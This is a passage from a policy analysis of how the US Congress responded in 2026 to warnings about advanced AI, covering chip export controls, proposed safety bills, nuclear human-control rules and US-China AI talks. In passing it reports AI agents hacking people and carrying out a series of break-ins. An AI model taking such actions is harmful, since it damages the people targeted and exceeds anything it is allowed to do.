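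This was a noticeable change for a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. The accord accepted that outsiders should check the companies' work, and it said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump could say, though, that he had dismissed only the prediction of extinction and that companies should obviously stop their agents from hacking people. When asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied that their leaders were "outstanding people".

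The accord helped members who wanted to wait. Johnson praised its "layers of internal and external review" and promised only that Congress would continue to deliberate. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". A senator who wanted a law could also build on the accord by proposing to make its audits compulsory, which the companies that had signed it would find awkward to oppose. Neither Cruz nor Thune had published such a bill by the end of the month.

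### Who changed position

Most of the members who were loudest in September were already on the same side of the debate before Coxon's post. The table compares what they wanted before 8 September with what they wanted at the end of the month.

| Member | Before 8 September | By 30 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Not an original sponsor of the main safety bills | A special session on AI | New demand, without a bill |
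| Kennedy | Not an original sponsor of the main safety bills | A compulsory kill switch | New bill |
| Warren | Strict AI rules and chip controls | A pause on advanced AI | Apparently a stronger demand |
| Hawley | Federal testing that need not finish before release | Mandatory testing before release | Stronger demand |
| Warner | Access for the National Security Agency 21 days before release | A safety board with enforceable standards and 45 days' access | Stronger demand |
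| Sanders | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | The same | Spoke louder |
| Lieu and Moran | Kill switch bill | The same | Spoke louder |
| Cruz | Probably already in talks on catastrophic risk | The same talks, now stalled | Little or none |
| Johnson | No AI safety bill scheduled | Self-regulation and the accord | None |

Hawley called for mandatory testing before release in a Washington Post op-ed on 29 September, but this was partly a return to an old position, since he and Blumenthal had already asked for it in their 2023 licensing plan. It is harder to tell whether the warnings moved Cruz. A bill that let the government block a model would be a large change from his SANDBOX Act, and he promoted the idea of a catastrophic risk bill on the television programme *The View* in the week of Coxon's post. But Gold had reported by 11 September that disagreements had re-emerged in Cruz's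 talks with Klobuchar, so the talks had probably begun before the warnings.

Kennedy and Luna are the best evidence that alarm changed anyone. Both are Republicans who asked for action while Trump was denying the danger, and Kennedy put his request into a bill. But no Republican had to vote against Trump, because no AI safety bill came to a recorded vote. Tillis disagreed with Trump publicly, but he was retiring and had less to lose than most.

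Some of the response crossed party lines. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that also aimed to start work on federal rules. Yet the most open disagreement on the Senate floor on 16 September was between two Republicans, Kennedy and Paul. Both accepted that superintelligence might be dangerous enough to need attention, but they could not agree on whether to legislate on it or study it.

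### Do crises produce bipartisan laws?

Solender observed that the parties now tend to resume cooperating in a crisis. He cited three laws from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol: a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. ABC News added the 2008 rescue of the financial system and the 2020 economic relief.

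The bank rescue is a better comparison than infrastructure, because many of those who voted for the rescue disliked it, while members of both parties had wanted to spend money on infrastructure for years. The House rejected the first version of the rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged the same day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. The gun law came a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In both cases Congress acted after people had seen the damage. In September 2026 the only known damage from AI agents was a series of break-ins, and the mass deaths described in the warnings had not happened.

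Warner thought this was how Congress worked. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said. Schatz argued for Warner's bill, but he similarly wanted the Senate to return before the election only if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise to deal with the subject afterwards.

The earlier laws also had the president's support. George W. Bush asked for the bank rescue, Trump's officials negotiated the 2020 relief with Democrats, and Joe Biden backed the other three. A Republican who voted for an AI safety law in September 2026 would have defied Trump a few weeks before an election. Trump's opposition probably explains the result at least as well as the lack of visible damage does, and one month is too little evidence to tell which mattered more.

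The test also lasted only three weeks, from Coxon's post to Cruz's objection, and the House was due to sit on just four days in that time. Congress can act that fast when its leaders have a bill ready and want to pass it, as they did in 2008. In November 2026, the Nvidia scandal helped chip controls that committees had already approved by wide margins. The main AI safety bills lacked that support, and their sponsors disagreed about who should do the testing and whether to preempt state laws.

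Some effects could take longer to appear. Many House Democrats were already discussing in September what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority, and by 2 October AI executives were preparing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026). After the election Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue and that senators were "beginning to wake up", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The same article reported that AI bills were still pending in December and cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails. A Democratic majority could give those bills hearings and floor time in the House without Republican support. In the Senate they would still need Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump could veto whatever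 passed.

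## Whether chip controls and an agreement with China are compatible

By early December 2026 the chip bills were closer to becoming law than any bill on AI safety. Some of the senators who want them also want an agreement with Beijing, and specialists on the two countries disagree about whether Washington can have both. Some think China will accept limits on AI only if it is losing. Others think that while the United States is trying to hold China back, Beijing will see any proposed limit as part of that effort.

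### Leverage and time

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, makes the leverage argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up, so it would refuse any limit that kept it behind. He wants to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip controls. He expects that Beijing would then see American AI as a grave threat and accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on American systems. He thinks it would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would expect a country with better AI to catch it cheating and retaliate.

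The United States has a large lead in hardware. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 top-end Nvidia chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If that is right, the size of the lead depends heavily on how well chip controls are enforced.

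A lead could also give the United States time, even if Beijing never signed an agreement. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would be afraid to regulate, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals were short of chips. Amodei has since said that he would accept a verifiable pause that included China but thinks one unlikely. In the meantime, he wants democracies to regulate the pace of development and use chip controls, among other measures, to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing", Newsweek reported.

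Even in McGuire's account, the Cold War gives the leverage argument only mixed support. He writes that nuclear talks with Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, although the United States had been well ahead throughout. The first agreed limits on missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire also notes that leading Chinese military strategists think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms control. People who believe that might resist concessions more strongly the further China fell behind.

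Leverage also leads to a deal only if the side that has it wants one. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China. A two-year lead would probably make him even less willing to limit American companies.

### Why Beijing might see talks as containment

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when American AI executives proposed an AI slowdown that month, Chinese state media called the idea an American containment strategy, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China.

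Members of Congress have given Beijing some grounds for its suspicion. In August 2025 John Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's. He sought "enduring" American dominance, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). Brian Mast told a Washington audience in June 2026 that keeping American chips from China would let the United States keep and extend its lead, according to an account published by Senator Banks's office (2026). Neither man described the lead as something to trade for an agreement.

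Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wrote in his newsletter that talks on technical safety would become "harder, not easier" if Washington publicly attributed China's progress to theft and loopholes. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire also works, called chip controls "an act of aggression", said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, and suggested loosening them in return for a safety pact.

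Xiao (2026), a Chinese scholar and deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has asked for less than Mallaby would offer. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but did not make lifting the existing controls a condition. Xiao also criticised Beijing for publishing no clear agenda of its own. Xiao's views may differ from the government's, but if Chinese officials share them, the timing of new controls could matter as much as their severity.

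Washington has had broad controls on chip sales to China since October 2022, and Beijing has still held talks with it on AI. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about the controls, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). McGuire says Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. Later that year the two countries agreed that a human, not an AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 they agreed to start a new dialogue, which Beijing announced as a formal outcome of the summit before Washington had issued a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

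Chip controls have therefore not prevented talks or a narrow promise about nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that they would not prevent a larger agreement, because the promise did not limit how China develops AI.

### What a president could trade

Opponents of putting the controls into law can argue that a president needs something to offer China in negotiations. While the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell sales lasted, a president could not promise China those chips without going back to Congress. Congress could lift the ban in the same bill that approved an agreement, but China would have to negotiate without knowing whether that bill would pass.

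It is hard to tell how much China would concede in exchange for chips. Feith testified that, by April 2026, China had received none of the H200 chips that Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell. He said Beijing might want its companies to rely on Huawei or be holding out for Blackwells, or Chinese companies might already have better chips by other means. According to an account from Fudan University, Trump said after the May summit that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The bill would take away a president's best offer if Beijing is holding out for Blackwells, but little bargaining power if it prefers Huawei.

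So far the administration has traded export controls for other things. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the administration's 2025 decision to allow sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, as partly a bargaining move and partly a response to Chinese pressure, including over raw materials. According to Feith, the administration also shelved a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. These episodes show that China has leverage, so tighter controls alone probably would not leave it too weak to refuse a deal. They also support Schumer's complaint that Trump negotiates over export controls. A statute would protect the controls from a president who might give them up for better trade terms.

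Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", and McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue. In their view, a statute on chip controls would not take away anything a president should be offering. But if chips are excluded, the main thing the United States has left to offer is a limit on its own AI. A member of Congress who will neither sell chips nor slow American companies has little to offer China except help with dangers that both countries already fear.

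That could be enough for a modest agreement. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, suggests starting with how to test models for extreme risks, and points out that Shanghai AI Lab has begun its own evaluations. He would not let either side share its methods for making models reveal sensitive data. Xiao proposes emergency contacts for serious AI incidents and joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Neither government would need a concession on chips to want these measures. A cap on frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because China would give up its chance to catch up.

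### Does China keep its word?

McGuire thinks China would probably break an agreement that limited its AI. He says China has a poor record on arms control commitments and that any such agreement would be "impossible to verify". Moolenaar made the same complaint more bluntly in June 2026, when he said China "will buy what it can and steal the rest" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026).

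Smuggling is good evidence that American chip controls are being evaded, but weaker evidence that China would break an agreement, because Beijing never agreed to obey American export law. China might still break an agreement, but hawks need to show that from its conduct under agreements it has signed. McGuire's reference to arms control is therefore more relevant than Moolenaar's reference to theft.

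In a September 2026 letter to Trump, seventeen Democratic senators pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached nuclear agreements that included ways to check compliance, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Governments write inspections into agreements because they do not trust each other, so distrust alone is a poor reason to refuse negotiations.

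The precedent does not refute McGuire's claim that nobody could verify limits on AI. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but the images can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. McGuire is not entirely consistent, since he expects fear of detection to keep China from cheating once the American lead is wide enough. He may mean that better AI would make detection possible later.

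### Chip tracking as a means of verification

The most detailed plan for verifying limits on AI training relies on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and their use. It describes the scheme as technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

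The location tracking in Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would do a much smaller part of that job. An inspector who knew that 10,000 chips were in a particular city would have a better idea where to look, but still wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

American tracking would also miss a lot of China's computing power, including Huawei's chips and chips smuggled before the requirement took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that controls even on legally sold American chips will depend on credible audits inside China, where American leverage is limited. China would presumably also want a way to check American data centres, and Cotton's bill does not provide one.

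The two policies can conflict. If controls succeed, Chinese companies will use more Chinese chips, which the United States cannot track. Selling China tracked chips might let the United States see more of what China has, but it would also give China more computing power. A treaty could avoid this choice by requiring both countries to register every advanced chip, whoever made it. China would have to consent, however, and it has little reason to accept a system that the United States designed to keep chips out of China.

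### Warren and Slotkin

Elizabeth Warren signed the senators' letter on 23 September, the same day she called for Congress to set chip policy by law. The two positions are consistent if she wants an agreement but will not offer chips in exchange, which is close to Singer's position. She would then need to offer China something else, and a week earlier she had backed a pause on advanced AI. McGuire and Warren would both exclude chips from a deal, but Warren has been much more willing to limit American companies.

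In December, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She presented the plan as a matter of national security and also wanted a joint congressional committee on AI safety. The plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). Slotkin had already joined Warren, Andy Kim and five other Democrats in opposing the H200 sales (Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*).

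Slotkin's plan addresses Mike Johnson's objection that China would overtake the United States if it stopped. If China is eight months behind and American developers stop completely, Chinese developers working at their present speed would reach today's American level in about eight months. If chip controls halved their speed, it would take them about sixteen months, giving the United States twice as long to persuade China to stop too.

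But halving China's speed would be very difficult. China would keep the chips it already has, and since it has bought few H200s, banning legal sales would take away little. Washington would have to stop chip smuggling and China's remote access to chips too. Slotkin's pause would also give up the growing gap that McGuire thinks would persuade Beijing to negotiate. Her plan makes more sense as a way to gain time than to gain leverage.

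Warren and Slotkin show that a member can support both chip controls and limits on American AI. Their positions are not evidence that Beijing would accept that combination. Neither has yet had to vote on an agreement that China made conditional on access to chips.

### What would settle the dispute

The defence bill could test the argument that chip controls make talks impossible. That argument will look much weaker if Congress passes the chip measures and Beijing still sends technical experts to the next dialogue, and stronger if Beijing cancels and blames the new law. Another meeting like Geneva, with Chinese diplomats coming mainly to complain about chips, would settle little. McGuire would see it as proof that Beijing wants technology more than safety, and Triolo could see it as proof that the controls had left no room for other topics.

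McGuire's forecast that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months can also be checked. After he made it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier. Better algorithms are also reducing the advantage from chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If the gap shrinks even after Congress closes the main loopholes, the controls will provide little leverage, and it would be better to trade them early, while China still wants them lifted.

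The answer also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls on the assumption that it is not close. If it is close, a lead of several months matters far more, but there may not be a year or two to widen that lead before negotiations begin. McGuire's plan works best if superintelligence is close enough to frighten Beijing but still leaves time for his controls to work.

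## What members have said and done about international AI commitments

Members of Congress have said far more about what the United States should keep from China than about commitments the two countries should make to each other. Neither chamber has held a recorded vote on an international AI commitment. Members have addressed such commitments directly only in legislation on nuclear weapons, letters to the administration, and remarks around the meetings between Trump and Xi.

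### Human control of nuclear weapons

Ed Markey introduced a Senate bill on 26 April 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that his partners in the House were Lieu, Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists Warren, Sanders and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, as cosponsors.

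The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". According to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban also covered systems that choose nuclear targets. A spending ban is one of the stronger tools Congress has over the armed forces, because an official who spends the money anyway breaks the law. Markey offered the same language as an amendment to that year's defence bill, Fox News reported, but it did not become law. Buck, the only Republican among the four original partners, resigned from the House in March 2024.

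In July 2024 Markey proposed a milder version with Sanders, Warren and Heinrich. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), dropped the spending ban and would have made it American policy to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had used almost the same words, so the senators were asking Congress to endorse existing military policy.

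Congress passed a narrower statement that December, in section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. According to the text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Unlike Markey's amendment, this wording covers only how the military carries out a president's decision, not how it informs one. In a crisis, a president could order a nuclear strike in person, as the policy requires, but do so because an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

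The omission seems to have been deliberate. The advocacy group Encode says it helped develop the provision with the offices of both Armed Services committees. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the policy lets the military use AI in early warning and strategic communications, while people keep the final decision. The section is also weaker than the 2023 bill because it has no spending ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its official title, which includes the term "sense of Congress", a form lawmakers normally use for opinions.

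Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, a few weeks before Congress passed the defence bill. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that the bill contained the same policy. Members of Congress seem to have said little in public about the Lima statement, which does not prove they approved of it. However, opponents had an obvious opportunity to object to the principle in the defence bill, and negotiators from both parties kept it.

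Their agreement is good evidence that the principle was uncontroversial, but weak evidence that they would support harder commitments. Nobody had to vote on section 1638 separately. The United States also gave up nothing by making the promise, even if China broke its side, because American commanders wanted people to control nuclear weapons anyway. If China cheated on a limit on frontier models, the United States would have given up progress it wanted. A senator who accepted the nuclear promise without inspections could therefore reasonably demand them for a limit on models.

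Congress has since added to its rules on military AI. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which will write policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, according to the research institute LawAI. Committee versions of the next defence bill also deal with autonomous weapons. These provisions apply only to American forces, but they could help a president keep a promise to China about military AI.

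### The Council of Europe convention

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply mainly to public bodies and companies working for them, and each government has some choice in how to deal with other companies. The convention excludes national defence, and China took no part in negotiating it.

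Signing the convention does not by itself bind the United States to its terms. In November 2024 Cruz complained that the administration had not sent the convention to the Senate. Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have sent it since. If so, the Foreign Relations Committee has never had it to consider.

The convention is therefore a poor guide to how senators would vote on an AI treaty. Cruz would probably have voted against the convention, because he objected to its substance as well as to the way Biden handled it. Members who want international AI rules do not seem to have campaigned for the convention. They may have thought it pointless under Trump, or cared more about dangerous models than about how government agencies use AI to decide who gets benefits.

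### The House Democrats' letters

The warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 led some Democrats to seek international as well as domestic action on AI. Six days after Jacob Coxon's post, House Democrats were circulating a letter from Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who wanted Trump to lead a "coordinated international effort" on AI. Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* that she wanted the effort to produce a global framework for AI development.

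A more specific letter followed on 18 September, addressed to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was handling the talks with China. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led it with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California. Twenty-six other Democrats signed, according to the committee's Democrats in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

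They asked the administration to aim for shared safety standards and "red lines" with China. They also wanted a permanent channel for emergencies and unusual events, measures to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. They argued that a model trained in one country could help someone cause a disaster in another, and that the two governments had no reliable way to warn each other.

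The signers made a modest request for a "focused and practical" dialogue, and the aims they listed did not include a pause or a cap on frontier models. The term "red lines" could cover either a ban on helping terrorists make a pathogen, which nearly everyone would support, or a ban on AI that improves itself, which would divide Congress. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract members as different as Greg Casar, who introduced his ban on superintelligence five days later, and Jim Costa, a moderate from California's farming region.

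Lieu and Beyer also signed. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the SAFE AI outline mentioned an agreement with China, so their signatures are better evidence that they want some kind of agreement. The 29 signers included Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate from Washington, who cannot vote on the House floor. The other 28 were about 13 per cent of House Democrats. Ro Khanna did not sign, although he publicly called for an agreement with inspections that month, so the list understates Democratic support for talks.

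### Van Hollen's letter to Trump

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators went further on 23 September, the day before the summit. IANS reported that the signers included Cantwell, Warren, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. Van Hollen and Duckworth sit on the Foreign Relations Committee, which would handle a treaty.

The senators asked Trump to raise AI with Xi himself and to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models. The word "formal" leaves the legal route open, since a president could conclude a formal agreement without asking Congress. The senators wanted the talks to cover testing standards, oversight of models and human control of autonomous systems. They also asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump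 To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

The senators thought neither country's safeguards were good enough. They noted that American developers submitted models for government testing only voluntarily. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it enforced these requirements. That uncertainty strengthens their case for verification, because Washington would learn very little about what Chinese developers were doing from an agreement that relied on each country's existing rules.

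The 17 senators' most ambitious proposal was a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, which they asked Trump to consider. Warren had backed a pause a week earlier, but some of the other signatories may only have wanted it discussed. It is reasonable to conclude that all 17 want a formal agreement with some means of checking compliance, but not that all of them support a pause.

The senators also argued that Congress should keep working on rules at home while the governments talked. Their position differs from Johnson's view that China is a reason not to impose a slowdown, and from the Sanders-Casar bill, under which American developers would pause before anyone knew whether China would. A president who agreed with Van Hollen could pursue testing rules immediately and leave a pause to the negotiations.

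Thirty members of the Democratic side did not sign. Some may never have seen the letter or may prefer to write their own, so not signing doesn't mean they opposed it. No Republicans signed, which is more significant, though it is hard to tell how many Van Hollen asked.

### Republicans before the summit

The best evidence of Republican support comes from the House. On 24 September Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, wrote to Trump with the AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus. The two men lead the caucus, which tries to write bipartisan legislation. They wanted stronger coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting, according to the caucus's announcement (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026).

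They also asked for clear consequences for anyone who used AI in cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The combination might appeal to other Republicans, because it presents cooperation with Beijing as part of a tough policy towards it. But the announcement names only Fitzpatrick and Suozzi, so it is firm evidence of the views of only one Republican, Fitzpatrick. It also doesn't show that he would support a treaty, because two governments can coordinate on testing without either promising to act on the results.

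Republican leaders were less specific. Johnson had said that Trump and Xi should make commitments to each other, but he did not say which ones. Barrasso defended Trump against Schumer's charge that Trump would give too much away. He said the United States could not keep leading other free countries if China stole its ideas and technology, according to IANS's *Republican senator rejects China ‘sellout’ charge* (2026). He took no position on an AI agreement in those remarks. Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to promote cheap American models so that Chinese ones would not dominate the market, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

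Republican senators wrote to Trump about Xi's visit, but on a subject other than AI. Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Ted Budd of North Carolina joined Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, in asking Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Seven Republicans signed in all, including Cruz, Wicker, Britt and Tim Scott, according to IANS. Because they were evidently willing to tell the president what to raise with Xi, the lack of a similar Republican letter on AI is more informative, though they may have cared more about the prisoners.

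### Responses to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

On the morning of the summit, Trump appeared unwilling to agree to anything on AI, writing that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was the American guardrail. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Bessent had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

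The White House announced the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) described a new US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. The dialogue's name therefore does not mean they have agreed to discuss limits on AI that exceeds human ability.

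Bessent's channel resembles what the House Democrats had requested a week earlier and the incident reporting that Fitzpatrick and Suozzi wanted. The White House did not announce any shared standards or red lines, or a formal agreement like the one Van Hollen sought. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

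Members of the different factions said much about the summit but little about the dialogue. The safety-minded members Jacobs, Lieu and Beyer had asked in advance for something like the dialogue. Sanders, a progressive, had wanted a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so a channel for reporting accidents fell far short of his goal. Schumer, Warren and Kim used Xi's visit to press for their chip bills, and Schumer told Trump to "draw a hard line", Roll Call reported. Daines, whose priority is steady contact with Beijing, welcomed the summit generally. The leading Republican hawks in the Senate, Cotton, Banks and Ricketts, do not appear to have taken a public position on the dialogue, nor do the populists Hawley and Blackburn.

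A Republican hawk could support the dialogue without trusting China. Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said safety talks give Washington useful knowledge of Beijing's progress and weaknesses. Cotton could easily use that argument to support sending engineers and intelligence officers to the meetings. But using the talks to gather intelligence would give Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible, which would make them less useful for safety.

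Some Democrats attacked the summit for reasons that could make an AI agreement harder to approve. Ron Wyden said China had broken "nearly every trade promise it has made", citing its promises to buy American farm goods and supply rare-earth minerals. Wyden did not apply the argument to AI, but anyone who accepts it has good reason to doubt a Chinese promise on AI too, and Republicans who wanted to vote against an agreement could quote him.

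Merkley cosponsored the 2023 nuclear bill, so he is a plausible supporter of an AI agreement. But he also signed the letter on religious prisoners and criticised Republicans for blocking a resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad. If the Senate considered a treaty, members like him might want to attach human rights conditions, which would need only a simple majority and which Beijing would probably reject.

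Democrats had reacted much the same way to the Beijing summit in May, where the two countries agreed to start new AI talks. Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, said that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had failed to advance any objective that mattered to Americans. The senators evidently did not think the AI talks were worth much, or did not want to give Trump credit for them.

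Days before that summit, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Ricketts led 16 senators from both parties in a resolution on the growing threat from China, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026). Coons also signed the statement in favour of dialogue, which does not contradict the resolution. No comparable bipartisan group of senators has backed an AI agreement with China.

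Under the 2023 changes to the reporting law, the senior Democrat on either chamber's foreign affairs committee can require the State Department, by written request, to report a non-binding arrangement. Meeks, who holds that position in the House, could use this power to find out what the September channel requires and whether Bessent obtained specific promises or only a line of communication.

### The Shenzhen talks

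Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, which would extend the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this commitment.

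Members of Congress seem to have said very little about either claim. The Nvidia scandal took up much of the attention they gave China that month, and without a text they had little to endorse or oppose. Members who had worked on autonomous weapons in the defence bill had the most reason to ask what Bessent meant. A person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds has taken part in a military decision, but many lawmakers would not call that meaningful control.

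If the administration writes the promise down, it may not have to tell Congress, because the reporting law exempts military arrangements. Senators who objected to Biden's handling of European agreements would then have a similar complaint about Trump.

### Which commitments have support in both parties

The table lists the main commitments that members have proposed or debated. "None known" means that no prominent Republican has publicly supported the commitment, not that all of them oppose it.

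| Commitment | Support among Democrats and independents | Support among Republicans | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Markey, Warren, Sanders, Lieu, Beyer | Buck in 2023, defence bill negotiators in 2024 | Policy statement in law |
| Reporting AI incidents to each other | 29 House Democrats, Suozzi | Fitzpatrick, the Trump administration | Letters and the September channel |
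| Coordinated testing | 17 senators, Suozzi | Fitzpatrick | Letters |
| Formal agreement with verification | 17 senators, Khanna in part | None known | Letter and remarks |
| Mutual pause on advanced AI | Sanders, possibly some of the 17 senators | None known | Letter and remarks |
| Worldwide ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | None known | Bill |
| Council of Europe convention | The Biden administration | None known, and Cruz objected | Signature only |

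The commitments with support from both parties would not limit how fast either country develops AI. Republicans have accepted human control of nuclear weapons, and at least one wants shared testing and incident reports. No prominent Republican in Congress has publicly called for a binding limit, with or without inspections, on what American and Chinese companies may build.

Some Republicans might support an international agreement if Trump asked. Nathaniel Moran and Celeste Maloy have cosponsored rules for American developers, and Kennedy and Luna called for action in September while Trump was denying the danger. None of the four has publicly addressed whether China should accept the same rules. Learning their positions would be more informative than another Democratic letter, because Democratic support for an agreement is already fairly clear and a treaty would need at least 20 Republican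 votes.

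## Which coalitions could reach the required votes

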